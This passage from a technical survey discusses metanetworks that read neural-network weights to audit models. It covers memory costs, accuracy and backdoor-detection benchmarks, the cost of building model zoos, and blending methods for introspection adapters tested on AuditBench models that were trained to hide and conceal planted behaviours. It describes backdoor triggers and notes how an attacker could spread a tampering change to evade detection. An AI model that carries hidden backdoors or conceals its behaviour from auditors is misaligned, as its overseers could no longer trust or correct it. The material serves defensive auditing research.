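time: Ld²(k₁ + 1)w₁² + Lk₂w₂².

The added 1 accounts for pooling. For a network with 100 layers of width 1,000, or 100 million weights, eight flat rounds with vectors of length 64 require storing 100 million × 8 × 64 ≈ 51 billion numbers. One round on the full graph and seven on the graph of layers, with vectors four times as long in the later rounds, require storing 100 million × 2 × 64 ≈ 13 billion, plus 100 × 7 × 256 = 179,200. The seven later rounds add almost nothing, and the total is about a quarter of the flat method's.

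However, the Ld² term remains, because hierarchy removes the memory needed for additional rounds but not for the first. Doubling the width still quadruples memory use, and with these settings the formula gives about 18 terabytes for 70 billion weights.

To make that first round more efficient, the researchers replaced message passing with a row-column layer. This layer updates each weight's vector using the averages over its row, column and whole matrix, and the vectors of the two neurons it connects. It needs only one learned calculation per weight, because the others apply to neurons, rows, columns or whole matrices. On the 21-million-weight ViT, the three-level version with this layer used about 14 gigabytes per training step, compared with 56 for a single flat round.

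The researchers also measured the largest ViT that each method could train on with one 64-gigabyte GPU. The limit was 22 million weights for the flat method and 29 million for the three-level method with ordinary message passing. The row-column version handled the largest ViT they tried, which had 86 million weights. This is a real improvement, but that ViT is still far smaller than a large language model.

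### Predicting accuracy and robustness

Fitting a model into memory is useful only if the predictions are good. The table shows how well each method predicts a network's test accuracy from its weights, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of networks that a method ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. The ResNet-18 networks have about 11 million weights, and the small ViTs have about 20,000. A dash means no reported result.

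| Method | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, all training data | Small ViTs | 21-million-weight ViTs | ViTs of varied size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | – | – | – |
| Tran, Vo and colleagues' metanetwork | – | – | 0.906 | – | – |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Flat graph transformer | 0.764 | 0.889 | 0.863 | – | – |
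| Two levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.917 | 0.862 | – |
| Two levels, row-column | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.863 |
| Three levels | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.927 | – |
| Three levels, row-column | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.849 |

Simple layer statistics beat the flat graph metanetwork on the 21-million-weight ViTs, 0.877 to 0.804, and by a larger margin on the ViTs of varied size. The flat method probably did worse, despite examining every weight, because it had enough memory for only one round on the 21-million-weight ViTs, so information could not travel beyond neighbouring neurons. On the small ViTs, where memory was not a constraint, going from two rounds to eight raised its score from 0.856 to 0.916, almost level with the hierarchical methods. Training then took 8.1 hours, compared with 3.5 for the three-level method.

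The hierarchical methods mostly do better than statistics on the larger ViTs, although the plain two-level version ranks the 21-million-weight ones slightly less accurately. Their advantage doesn't come from having more learned weights of their own, since the three-level version still scored 0.936 when shrunk to the size of the flat metanetwork.

Hierarchy helps most when there are few training examples. With a tenth of the ResNet-18 training data, the flat method scores 0.744 and the hierarchical ones about 0.85, while with all the data they are nearly equal. A similar pattern appeared with an artificial target, an estimate of how strongly a small change in a network's input can affect its output. The three-level method needed a fifth of the data to match the flat one, but this target suits a hierarchical method because the researchers computed it layer by layer and block by block. SANE's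 low scores are less informative, because its developers originally trained it on about five times as many networks as were available here.

The results are less impressive for predicting robustness, or how badly a classifier does on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. On the 21-million-weight ViTs, layer statistics scored 0.899, the flat method 0.873 and the hierarchical methods between 0.914 and 0.938. On ResNet-18 with all the training data, statistics scored 0.864, the flat method 0.867, the best hierarchical method 0.870 and SANE 0.632. With a tenth of the data, statistics scored highest at 0.847, compared with 0.839 for the best hierarchical method.

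These tests also cover a narrower size range than the full collection of ViTs. The collection goes up to 86 million weights, but for the scores in the table the researchers trained on ViTs with at most 48 million, because larger ones would have made the flat baseline too computationally demanding. They tested on six new architectures with 2.4 to 33.5 million weights.

Every method did much worse on a separate stress test of nine architectures with 60 to 86 million weights. Layer statistics gave the best ranking of these networks, with a τ of 0.445, compared with 0.207 for the hierarchical method and 0.079 for the flat one. Only the hierarchical method's numerical predictions beat always guessing the average accuracy, and only barely, with an R² of 0.046. The test is hard partly because the large networks are also more accurate, averaging 83% against 55% for the training networks, so a method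 has to extrapolate in both size and accuracy. The row-column version can fit an 86-million-weight ViT into memory, but it can't predict much about the network.

### Detecting backdoors in image classifiers

Detecting backdoors is much closer to what an auditor wants than predicting accuracy. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* tests backdoor detection on ResNet-18 classifiers with three kinds of trigger. The triggers are a small white patch in the corner of the image, the same patch blended in faintly, and a slight warping of the whole image. For each kind, the researchers trained 200 backdoored networks, adding the trigger to 5% to 50% of the training images and relabelling those images as a class of the attacker's choice.

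Every backdoored network has a clean twin with the same training settings and random seed. The researchers kept each pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the settings. The table gives the AUROC for each trigger and for a fourth task, identifying which attack, if any, had been used on a network.

| Method | White patch | Faint patch | Warping | Which attack |
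|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.959 |
| Flat graph transformer | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 | 0.968 |
| Two levels | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Two levels, with a graph transformer on the layers | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The best method separates the two groups almost perfectly. It uses a graph transformer on the small graph of layers, which lets distant layers exchange information directly. The same kind of transformer fails on two of the triggers when applied to the full graph, so pooling the full graph into layers matters too. On the faint patch, the flat graph metanetwork flagged every network as backdoored.

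Layer statistics again perform surprisingly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.986 for every trigger. Despite this high AUROC, they missed about 22% of the networks with a white-patch backdoor at the threshold used in the test, while the best hierarchical method missed less than 1%.

These are strong results for networks of 11 million weights, but the backdoors were not subtle. The attacks changed between 2,500 and 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the success of layer statistics suggests that this affected whole layers. The collection also contains no networks trained on harmlessly altered images, so a detector could partly be responding to unusual training data. Each detector was also tested on the same kinds of attack it was trained on.

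### Is memory the real obstacle?

Memory looks like a solvable engineering problem. A metanetwork can read one block of weights at a time, compute the block's messages, add them to a running total for each neuron, and discard the edge features before reading the next block. In later rounds, it can recompute an edge's features from the original weight and the saved vectors of the two neurons. A model like Llama-3.3-70B has only a few million neurons, so a set of neuron vectors with 64 numbers each takes up less than a gigabyte. *Sobek* (2026) uses this kind of streaming in another kind of graph network, and computes the same outputs and derivatives without storing the full set of messages. Knyazev and colleagues also note that processing a fraction of the weights at a time reduces memory use but takes longer.

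The time required seems manageable. The three-level row-column version took 0.23 seconds to process a 21-million-weight ViT on one GPU. At the same speed per weight, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 12 minutes, plus streaming time. A training step would take about half an hour. Training for 100 passes through about 2,500 checkpoints, the number used in the ViT experiment, would take roughly 130,000 GPU-hours. Few academic groups could afford that, but a large AI company could.

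*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* offers a different way to save memory, although its purpose was to make metanetworks work across networks of different widths. In its most restricted design, weights have no feature vectors. Each weight multiplies the vector that passes along its edge, much as it does in the original network. Memory only has to hold the neurons' vectors and the weights themselves. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

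The restriction can discard information. If a neuron has incoming weights of 5 and −5 from two neurons with identical vectors, the messages cancel, as if neither connection existed. The researchers saw no loss of performance from this in their experiments, but they tested only small networks and no transformers.

It is less clear whether faint signals survive pooling. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and tampering doubles all 4,096 weights leading into one neuron. If the weights started with a mean of zero and the same spread everywhere, the standard deviation of the whole matrix would rise by only 0.04%. Ordinary differences in training could easily hide that. The maximum would be a better clue, because one of the doubled weights would probably be the largest in the matrix. But an attacker who knew this could spread the change over more weights and keep each within the normal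 range.

A hierarchical metanetwork pools learned features instead of raw weights, so it doesn't necessarily lose such a signal. If the round before pooling learns to give a suspicious neuron an extreme value, taking the maximum will preserve that value, even among thousands of ordinary neurons. For this to work, the metanetwork must learn from its training examples what a suspicious neuron looks like, and the pattern must be detectable from the weights around each neuron, because that one round uses nothing else. A function spread along a chain of neurons is again harder to detect, because pooling preserves how the layers connect but not which neuron connects to which.

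For tasks that require changing individual weights, the researchers' network-editing version saves the neuron-level vectors and combines them with the pooled ones at the end. Otherwise, every neuron in a layer would receive the same information. An auditor who wants to locate an alteration would need a similar way to keep neuron-level detail.

The existing benchmarks can hardly settle the matter. When the researchers removed the round before pooling, the three-level method predicted the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks just as well (τ of 0.898 without the round and 0.893 with it), so the detailed connections between neurons added nothing for that task. They did not repeat this comparison for backdoors, where it would be more interesting. The most informative version would use backdoors that leave layer statistics unchanged, so that a method could succeed only by using connections that those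 statistics do not capture. Until someone runs such a test, it will be unclear whether a metanetwork that can process 70 billion weights would miss the few thousand that an auditor cares about.

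## Can the shortage of large trained models be overcome?

Each training example for a metanetwork is a whole trained model. Photographs for an image classifier cost almost nothing to collect, but a metanetwork for large language models needs many large language models, each of which is expensive to train. Saving more checkpoints from the same run doesn't help much, because they are nearly identical.

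Public models are numerous, but most of those that researchers can trace are modified copies of a small number of others. According to theCUBE Research, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026.

### Millions of files, few pretraining runs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its developer starts from another model's weights and then trains, compresses or merges them, but not if the model only shares another's architecture or code. Alibaba says its Qwen family, one of the largest, has more than 460 models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, lists fewer Qwen derivatives (151,448), along with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research.

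*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) traced about 250,000 models on Hugging Face back to the models they started from. A model tree is a base model and all the models descended from it. Half of the models belonged to 20 trees, and over 70% belonged to the 196 trees with at least 100 members. These shares are approximate because the study could only include models whose pages name a base.

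The number of independent pretraining runs is harder to estimate. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers about 1,500 mainline open language models, but these probably come from far fewer runs, since developers often release several versions of one base model.

Whether models descended from the same base count as separate examples depends on what the auditor wants to know. Every fine-tuned model is a new example if the auditor is studying what fine-tuning changed, but if the auditor wants to know whether somebody planted a function during pretraining, all the descendants of a base share the same answer. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 models descended from five bases, two of which contain a planted function. The auditor has only five independent labels. An irrelevant feature of the weights that is equally likely to be high or low in each base has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. Out of 3,000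 such features, about 94 would look like perfect detectors, and each would be wrong about a sixth base half the time.

Public models are also poorly labelled. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that a third of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had no model card. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A metanetwork needs a correct label for each training example, and public model cards do not document hidden behaviours.

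The model populations used in current research show the same shortage. Horwitz and colleagues built a collection of 14,000 models for their experiments, but all descend from five base models.

| Population | Models | Weights in each | Separate runs from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues | 120,000 | 4,970 | 120,000 |
| Language models for the mixture task of Wolanowsky and colleagues | 3,000 | Up to 150,000 | 3,000 |
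| Collection of Horwitz and colleagues | 14,000 | Up to about 700 million | 5 |
| Training LoRAs for the 30B LoRAcle | 13,400 | 30 billion | 1 |
| Main AuditBench set | 56 | 70 billion | 1 |

### What a zoo of large models would cost

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

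6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs about $9 million. A zoo of 3,000 such models, the number in Wolanowsky and colleagues' mixture task, would cost about $26 billion. An auditor could not afford this even if the assumed speed and price were each wrong by a factor of two.

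Frontier models cost far more to train. On the same assumptions, one training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and 3,000 would cost about $420 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. Even if every developer shared its weights, 200 models would be a small dataset for this field.

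### Training on narrow networks and testing on wide ones

Training a metanetwork on small networks and then applying it to large ones would take much less compute than training it on large ones. Ordinary graph metanetworks accept networks of any width, but their predictions often get worse as the networks get wider. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, from October 2026, changes the design so that a metanetwork trained on small networks can also make accurate predictions about wider ones.

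The method uses the fact that a narrow network and a wide one can compute the same function. In the two-neuron network from the first section, neuron A has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and neuron B has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 5. Suppose we replace each neuron with two copies that keep its incoming weight and have half its outgoing weight. The hidden layer then has four neurons, with incoming weights 2, 2, −1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. For an input of 1, both copies of A pass on 2, so the output is 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. For an input of −2, both copies of B pass on 2, so the output is 2 × 2.5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10. Both outputs are the same as in the original network.

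A metanetwork should give the same answer for both versions. An ordinary one doesn't, because one version has more outgoing weights and they are smaller, but three changes fix this.

The first is fan-in rescaling, which multiplies each weight by the number of neurons that feed into its layer. The outgoing weights of the narrow network become 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 2 = 10. In the wide network they become 1.5 × 4 = 6 and 2.5 × 4 = 10, so each copy now has the same outgoing weight as the original.

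Next, each neuron averages its incoming messages instead of adding them. If the messages were the rescaled weights, their sum at the output neuron would be 16 in the narrow network and 32 in the wide one, but their average would be 8 in both. Finally, the metanetwork averages over the neurons in each hidden layer when it makes its prediction. None of these changes limits what the metanetwork can learn about networks of a single width.

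### Why the matrix-product version goes further

Copies don't have to share the outgoing weight equally. If the two copies of A have outgoing weights 1 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 1.5, they still contribute 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 for an input of 1. After rescaling, the four outgoing weights are 4, 8, 10 and 10. Suppose the metanetwork has learned to square each weight before averaging. Its average is 68 for the narrow network and for the equal split, but 70 for the unequal one, although all three networks compute the same function.

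The matrix-product version, the restricted design that also saves memory, prevents this because each weight only multiplies the vector of the neuron at the other end. The two copies of A have the same vector h, so splitting a weight of 12 unequally gives 4h + 8h = 12h, and splitting it equally gives 6h + 6h = 12h. The total is the same for every such split if messages travel only in the direction of the network's computation. If they also travel backwards, the split has to meet an extra condition.

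The matrix-product version is also less sensitive to weight changes that hardly affect the function. For example, a layer could have 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, with every weight equal to 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. With the right pattern of signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the layer shrinks any vector to at most 1/32 of its length. A wider layer of this kind shrinks vectors even more. But fan-in rescaling turns every weight into 1 or −1 at any width, so a metanetwork that processes weights one at a time may receive a strong signal from a layer that does almost nothing. The matrix-product version reproduces the cancellation because it multiplies by the whole matrix.

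The restriction can also discard information, as in the earlier example of cancelling messages. The experiments did not include the kind of small planted change an auditor might look for.

### Training settings decide whether it works

Developers train large and small models separately, from different random starting weights, rather than copying the small model's neurons to make the large one. Whether the two models end up similar depends on how the training settings change with width.

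*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* compares the default rules in PyTorch, a widely used software library, with those of maximal-update parameterisation (μP). With the Adam family of optimisers, the default rules keep the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the same at every width. μP divides it by the layer's width for hidden and output weights, and starts the output weights smaller. Without this correction, each step changes a wide network's behaviour more than a narrow one's, because each neuron adds up the effects of more weight changes, which tend to act in the same direction.

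Under μP, the hidden neurons of a trained network with one hidden layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that doesn't depend on width. Going from 24 neurons to 1,024 is then like polling 1,024 people instead of 24 from the same population. The averages become more precise but stay about the same, so a metanetwork that works with averages should produce similar outputs. Under the default rules, wide networks drift away from narrow ones and don't approach a common limit.

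*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* proves that under μP the gap between performance at the training width and at larger widths shrinks to zero as the training width grows. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the proof needs stronger assumptions about the property being predicted. It also needs the narrow and wide networks to have the same data, optimiser and distribution of training lengths, but developers usually train larger models for longer.

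A developer could use the method to audit its own model by training thousands of narrow versions with its own recipe. An outside auditor would first have to find out the recipe and get the data.

### Results at up to 42 times the training width

The researchers trained the networks for these experiments independently at each width. In the first task, each network encodes one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its brightness, and the metanetwork has to identify what the picture shows. For handwritten digits, the metanetwork learned from 51,000 networks with hidden layers of width 24 and was tested on networks up to width 1,024, about 42 times as wide. Because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, the widest networks had about 1,500 times as many weights as the training networks. For pictures of clothing, the tests went up to 32 times the training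 width.

The second task was to predict the accuracy of convolutional image classifiers. The metanetwork learned from 8,000 networks with 16 channels per layer and was tested on networks with up to 512.

On every dataset, the duplication-based changes improved performance at larger widths, and the matrix-product version improved it further. Both did better on networks trained with μP. Only the matrix-product version on μP-trained networks kept performance almost constant across all widths.

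The comparison with the default rules is partly confounded, because very wide networks trained with those rules also encoded their pictures less well, which made the metanetwork's task harder. The researchers conclude that the poorer encoding explains only part of the decline.

At 512 channels under μP, a standard graph metanetwork ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.761. But its numerical predictions were much worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of −1.450. The duplication-based changes raised R² to 0.714 and barely changed τ, which was 0.756. In this case, the changes only corrected the scale of the predictions. An alarm with a fixed threshold would need that correction, but choosing the best of several models requires only a good ranking.

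### From narrow networks to a language model

If the method worked on transformers, it would save a great deal of money. Making a 70-billion-weight model 42 times narrower cuts the number of weights in its hidden matrices by a factor of about 1,800. Under the earlier assumptions, training such a model on the same 15 trillion tokens would cost about $5,000, and a zoo of 3,000 would cost about $15 million. The real costs would be higher, because embedding matrices shrink more slowly and GPUs run narrow models less efficiently, but a large company or a government could still afford the zoo.

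The largest test networks have about 4.7 million weights and none is a transformer, so the evidence is far from showing that the method works on large language models. The method also handles only differences in width, while language models differ in depth as well. The researchers say it is unclear whether equally simple changes would work for depth.

Planted behaviour raises two further doubts. Averaging, like pooling, can hide a single altered neuron, and does so more easily in wider networks. The neuron makes up 1/24 of a layer average at width 24 but only 1/1,024 at width 1,024. A narrow model may also be unable to learn the behaviour that worries the auditor. For example, a network too small to follow a conversation can't deceive subtly in one, so it can't provide training examples of that behaviour.

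### One reader for each family

Most public models belong to a few large trees, so Horwitz and colleagues address the shortage by training a separate expert metanetwork for each tree rather than one for all models.

They first tested how much a shared ancestor helps. They trained two groups of 500 small image classifiers, each on 25 classes picked at random from the same 50. In one group, every network started from different random weights. In the other, every network started from the same model, which had been trained for a single pass through images of other classes. They then trained a linear metanetwork, which multiplies each weight by a learned number and adds up the results, to predict which classes each network had trained on. Its accuracy was 84.4% for the networks with a shared start and 50.2% for the others, compared with 50% for random guessing.

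Networks trained from the same starting weights mostly keep their neurons in the same order, but unrelated networks don't. Adding training examples from other trees (families of models that descend from different ancestors) can even reduce accuracy. Horwitz and colleagues reached 84.4% accuracy on one tree after training on 350 models from it. Accuracy on that tree fell to 75.2% when they added 350 models from a second tree and to 68.6% with a third, then rose to 72.4% with a fourth.

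Learning across trees may still be possible despite these results. A linear metanetwork can't handle reordered neurons, but graph metanetworks are designed to. Horwitz and colleagues also tried a graph method on their larger models, and it performed close to chance, but they had to restrict it to one layer and shrink it to fit into 24 gigabytes of memory. A fair test would compare the two approaches on networks small enough for both.

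A linear expert can be impractically large. For one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it needed up to 1.4 billion weights, about twice as many as the generator itself. The researchers' own design, ProbeX, needs about 2.5 million. It multiplies the layer's weight matrix X by a set of learned vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, called probes, and computes

y = T Σᵢ Mᵢσ(VXuᵢ).

Here V shortens each result, σ sets negative numbers to zero, Mᵢ processes the result of probe i, and T turns the sum into a prediction. Training takes under ten minutes per layer on a small GPU. ProbeX in effect runs one layer on learned inputs, so it both reads the weights and computes with them.

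The table shows how accurately three methods identified the classes used to fine-tune 4,000 larger image classifiers. Each classifier was fine-tuned on 50 of 100 classes, so guessing again gives 0.5.

| Base model | Layer statistics | Linear expert | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.631 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| DINO | 0.511 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| MAE | 0.502 | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.522 | 0.663 | 0.885 |

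Layer statistics predicted accuracy and detected crude backdoors well, but they barely beat guessing on the three transformers. Each class makes up only 2% of a model's fine-tuning data, so this test is more demanding than most of the earlier ones. The result is good evidence that a specialist can pick up detail that summary statistics miss.

ProbeX can also recognise subjects that none of its training models had learned. Horwitz and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each copy of Stable Diffusion on five to ten pictures of one subject, and trained ProbeX to match the weights with a numerical representation of the subject's name. It then picked the right name out of 30 new ones for 89.8% of models. In a harder version with only five models per subject, it picked the right name out of 150 new ones for 50.5%. In early trials on the ordinary image classifiers, ProbeX did not generalise to new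 classes. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that the layers connecting text and images in Stable Diffusion explain the difference.

### What family specialists give up

An expert can't read models from a new tree, so each new base needs its own expert. For known trees, a simple routing step assigned every model correctly by choosing the tree with the closest average weights. Training a new expert is quick, but producing its training examples takes longer. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models for each of the four image-classifier bases.

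For a language model, that still takes far less compute than pretraining. The LoRAcle developers do much the same when they train many small LoRAs on a single base model. This approach largely removes the shortage for questions about fine-tuning, if the auditor has the base model and can plant realistic examples of the behaviour.

Comparing models within one tree can't answer questions about the base itself, because if the base was tampered with, the tree has no clean members to compare. Averaging existing models to make new examples doesn't help either, because the averages belong to the same tree. A newly pretrained frontier model is the hardest case, since its tree has only one member and its developer may not release the weights.

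### Moving a model into another architecture

*CrossGMN* suggests a way to work across different architectures. Its method takes a trained network and an initialized second network with a different architecture, and predicts better weights for the second. A graph metanetwork processes both at once, with extra edges connecting the neurons in matching layers. Renumbering the first network's neurons doesn't change the predicted weights, and renumbering the second's reorders them to match. In principle, an auditor could use this kind of method to convert an unfamiliar model to an architecture that an existing metanetwork can process.

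So far the researchers have tested CrossGMN only as a way to speed up compression. They prune a network to a smaller size, use CrossGMN to adjust the smaller network's weights, and then train it to imitate the original. On networks that encode handwritten digits, the adjustment cut the number of training steps by a median factor of up to 8.89. The gains for image classifiers were much smaller, between 1.04 and 1.25 times in most settings, and CrossGMN did worse than pruning alone when the attention dimension of vision transformers was halved.

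Transfer to new architectures was mixed. A version trained on four shapes of image classifier gave a speedup of 1.38 on an unseen wider shape but slowed training on a deeper one, with a factor of 0.87, so depth was again harder than width. In one test, CrossGMN achieved a speedup of 5.20 with the edges between the two networks and 3.18 without them, so much of the benefit comes from improving the pruned network without using the original.

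The networks had at most about 210,000 weights. Even at a much larger scale, conversion wouldn't add independent pretraining runs, because it only changes a model's form. It could also remove what the auditor is looking for. CrossGMN learns to make the small network's outputs match the original's on sample inputs, so if none of those inputs contains a backdoor's trigger, the small network may lack the backdoor.

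## Do results from model zoos carry over to real checkpoints?

Training examples that take little compute to produce can make up for the shortage of large models only if the metanetwork still works on models that somebody else made. Researchers usually build a zoo with one recipe, train the metanetwork on most of it and test it on the rest. An auditor's checkpoint comes from another developer, whose recipe may be unknown. A distribution shift is a mismatch between the models a metanetwork learned from and those an auditor applies it to. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which proposes a common representation for networks of different architectures, warns that predictions of performance can be unreliable outside the architectures and data on which researchers evaluated them.

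### How a real checkpoint can differ

A real checkpoint may come from a different base model, which usually requires a new reader, or it may have different layer widths or more layers.

The developer may also have fine-tuned with a different learning rate, number of steps, optimiser or training objective, such as imitating example replies or earning a reward. A higher learning rate usually moves the weights further, even with the same data. The developer may have chosen another LoRA rank or fine-tuned all the weights. The data may also be of an unfamiliar type, such as news stories when the reader was trained on models fine-tuned on chats.

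Developers also alter models after training. Some merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. In an equal average of two models, the update of strength 15 from the first section would shrink to 7.5 and mix with the other model's changes. Others quantise a model, rounding its weights to a coarse grid to save memory. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.413 to 0.414 and the developer then rounds it to 0.41. An auditor who subtracts the original base weight gets −0.003, which is three times too large and has the wrong sign.

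Finally, most training examples in this field have one planted behaviour each, while a commercial fine-tune changes many things at once.

### A perfect score from the wrong clue

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 clean models by fine-tuning a base model on customer-service chats. To make 1,000 backdoored ones, the researcher does the same and then trains for another 500 steps on examples that contain a trigger. The extra steps push the weights further from the base. Say this distance is between 0.8 and 1.2 for every clean model and between 1.4 and 1.8 for every backdoored one. A detector that measures only the distance, and raises an alarm above 1.3, has an AUROC of 1. Testing it on a random fifth of the collection won't reveal that it detects the extra training rather than the backdoor, because the test models come from the same two recipes.

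An auditor then applies the detector to six public models, whose developers trained them for very different lengths of time. The weight differences have sizes 0.8, 1.9 and 2.4 for the three clean models and 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0 for the three backdoored ones. The backdoored model has the larger weight difference in only four of the nine clean-backdoored pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The alarm flags two of the clean models and misses one of the backdoored ones.

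Clues to a model's training recipe are easy to find in its weights, as Eilertsen and colleagues showed by recovering training settings from weights. A metanetwork that can tell backdoored models from clean ones by their recipes gets little further training signal to learn what a backdoor looks like.

Several controls would expose the shortcut. For example, the researcher could give each backdoored model a clean twin with the same settings, including 500 extra steps on harmless examples in the same format, so that the size of the change would be about the same in both classes. The ResNet-18 backdoor tests in an earlier section used clean twins, but without harmless extra examples of this kind.

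Another useful control is to predict the label without a metanetwork, from the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the update. If that works equally well, the metanetwork's score is no evidence that it detects backdoors. A stricter control is to train the metanetwork on models from all recipes but one, then test it on models from the remaining recipe.

Near-copies cause a related problem, so *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* keeps all checkpoints from one run on the same side of the split, as Schürholt and colleagues did in their zoos. The networks in a zoo can also be too similar, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* criticises an older ResNet-18 zoo whose networks differ only in their random seed. Predicting accuracy in that zoo mostly means predicting the effect of the seed, which has little to do with how the models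 people use differ from each other.

### Making new examples by blending models

Introspection adapters, which make a fine-tuned model describe its own training, show the problem at a larger scale. Boëlle and colleagues trained one on the 520 models that Shenoy and colleagues had built on Qwen3-14B. After 300 steps, the adapter had been trained on each model about 18 times and had memorised them, with a training loss below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99% for each correct token. Its results on AuditBench peaked at about the same point and then got slightly worse.

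Their method, *WaXup*, published in November 2026, creates additional examples without any more fine-tuning. It takes two models θᵢ and θⱼ that share a base and averages their weights:

θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

where λ is between 0 and 1. This works because models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be averaged without breaking, and the blend shows some of both behaviours. Unrelated models don't have this property.

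A blend also needs a correct answer. If the answers are short, the training loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two original answers. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a basketball model and a Harry Potter model would weight the loss for "basketball" at 70% and the loss for "Harry Potter" at 30%. For AuditBench, where the descriptions are whole sentences, Boëlle and colleagues used equal blends and had a language model combine the two descriptions. One blend combined a model that writes in metaphors of frozen lakes with one that mentions people whose surnames begin with M. The 520 models yielded 16,778 combined descriptions.

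On AuditBench, the researchers asked each of the 56 Qwen models 50 questions and measured the share of answers that identified the hidden behaviour. When blends made up 75% of the training examples, the share was 4.7 percentage points higher than without them, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. The comparison averages six training runs for each method and uses each adapter's best point in training, as measured on the test models themselves. Randomly scaling the training models' weight differences up or down stopped the decline late in training but didn't raise the peak, so the benefit came from blending, not just from varied inputs.

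The grading was fairly lenient because the judge model also accepted answers that only pointed an auditor in the right direction. A human grader gave the same verdict on 89 of 100 answers.

The gains varied a lot with how the AuditBench models had learned to behave and to conceal:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Gain when concealment training used ordinary fine-tuning | Gain when it used KTO |
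|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Invented documents | 3.7 points | 0.36 points |

KTO also steers a model away from its original confessions. On models trained with both documents and KTO, the adapter without blends was barely better than no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models are too far from the training examples for blends to help. Neither documents nor KTO alone explains why blends failed here, because blends helped with documents in one column and with KTO in the other. AuditBench models also differ from the training models in several ways at once, with unfamiliar behaviours, updates of rank 64 or 128 instead of 16, and training against confession. The result is a useful test of overall robustness, but it can't show which difference hurts performance most.

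Boëlle and colleagues studied rank separately by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on each of 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. The adapter had to name the task. The table gives a judge's average score out of 5, first without blends and then with them.

| Rank of training models | Test models of rank 1 | Test models of rank 16 | Test models of rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 / 4.24 | 3.87 / 4.17 | 3.89 / 4.19 |
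| 16 | 4.63 / 4.82 | 4.64 / 4.87 | 4.63 / 4.89 |
| 64 | 4.53 / 4.78 | 4.62 / 4.84 | 4.60 / 4.84 |

The rank of the test models hardly affects the scores, even without blends. The rank of the training models matters much more, and training on rank-1 examples lowers scores by about 0.7 points. This helps auditors, who can choose the rank of their training examples but not the rank of the models they receive. Blends raise scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points nearly everywhere, including where the ranks match, so they mostly improve the adapter in general, not its handling of different ranks. The pattern differed slightly on Goel and colleagues' hidden topics, where an adapter trained on rank-1 models scored 4.73 on rank-1 test models and between 4.57 and 4.64 on higher ranks. Blending recovered up to 0.1 points of that loss.

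The researchers also changed the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for the test models, which lowered the adapter's scores. The version with blends recovered faster as the number of training models grew. When rank and learning rate changed together, blends made little difference to this recovery at a learning rate of 0.00007, close to the 0.0001 used in training, but helped more at 0.0002 and 0.0005.

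However, these task experiments test recognition more than description. For each of the 90 test tasks, the researchers split the data in half and fine-tuned one model on each half. They put one model in the training set with the task's description and used the other for testing. The adapter was therefore trained on the exact answer to every test question, paired with a closely related model. A lookup that finds the most similar training model and copies its description would be a useful baseline.

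Blending can't produce behaviours that none of the original models have. Boëlle and colleagues also expect that larger changes in training, such as a move from imitation to reinforcement learning, will remain difficult.

### Where the adapters come from

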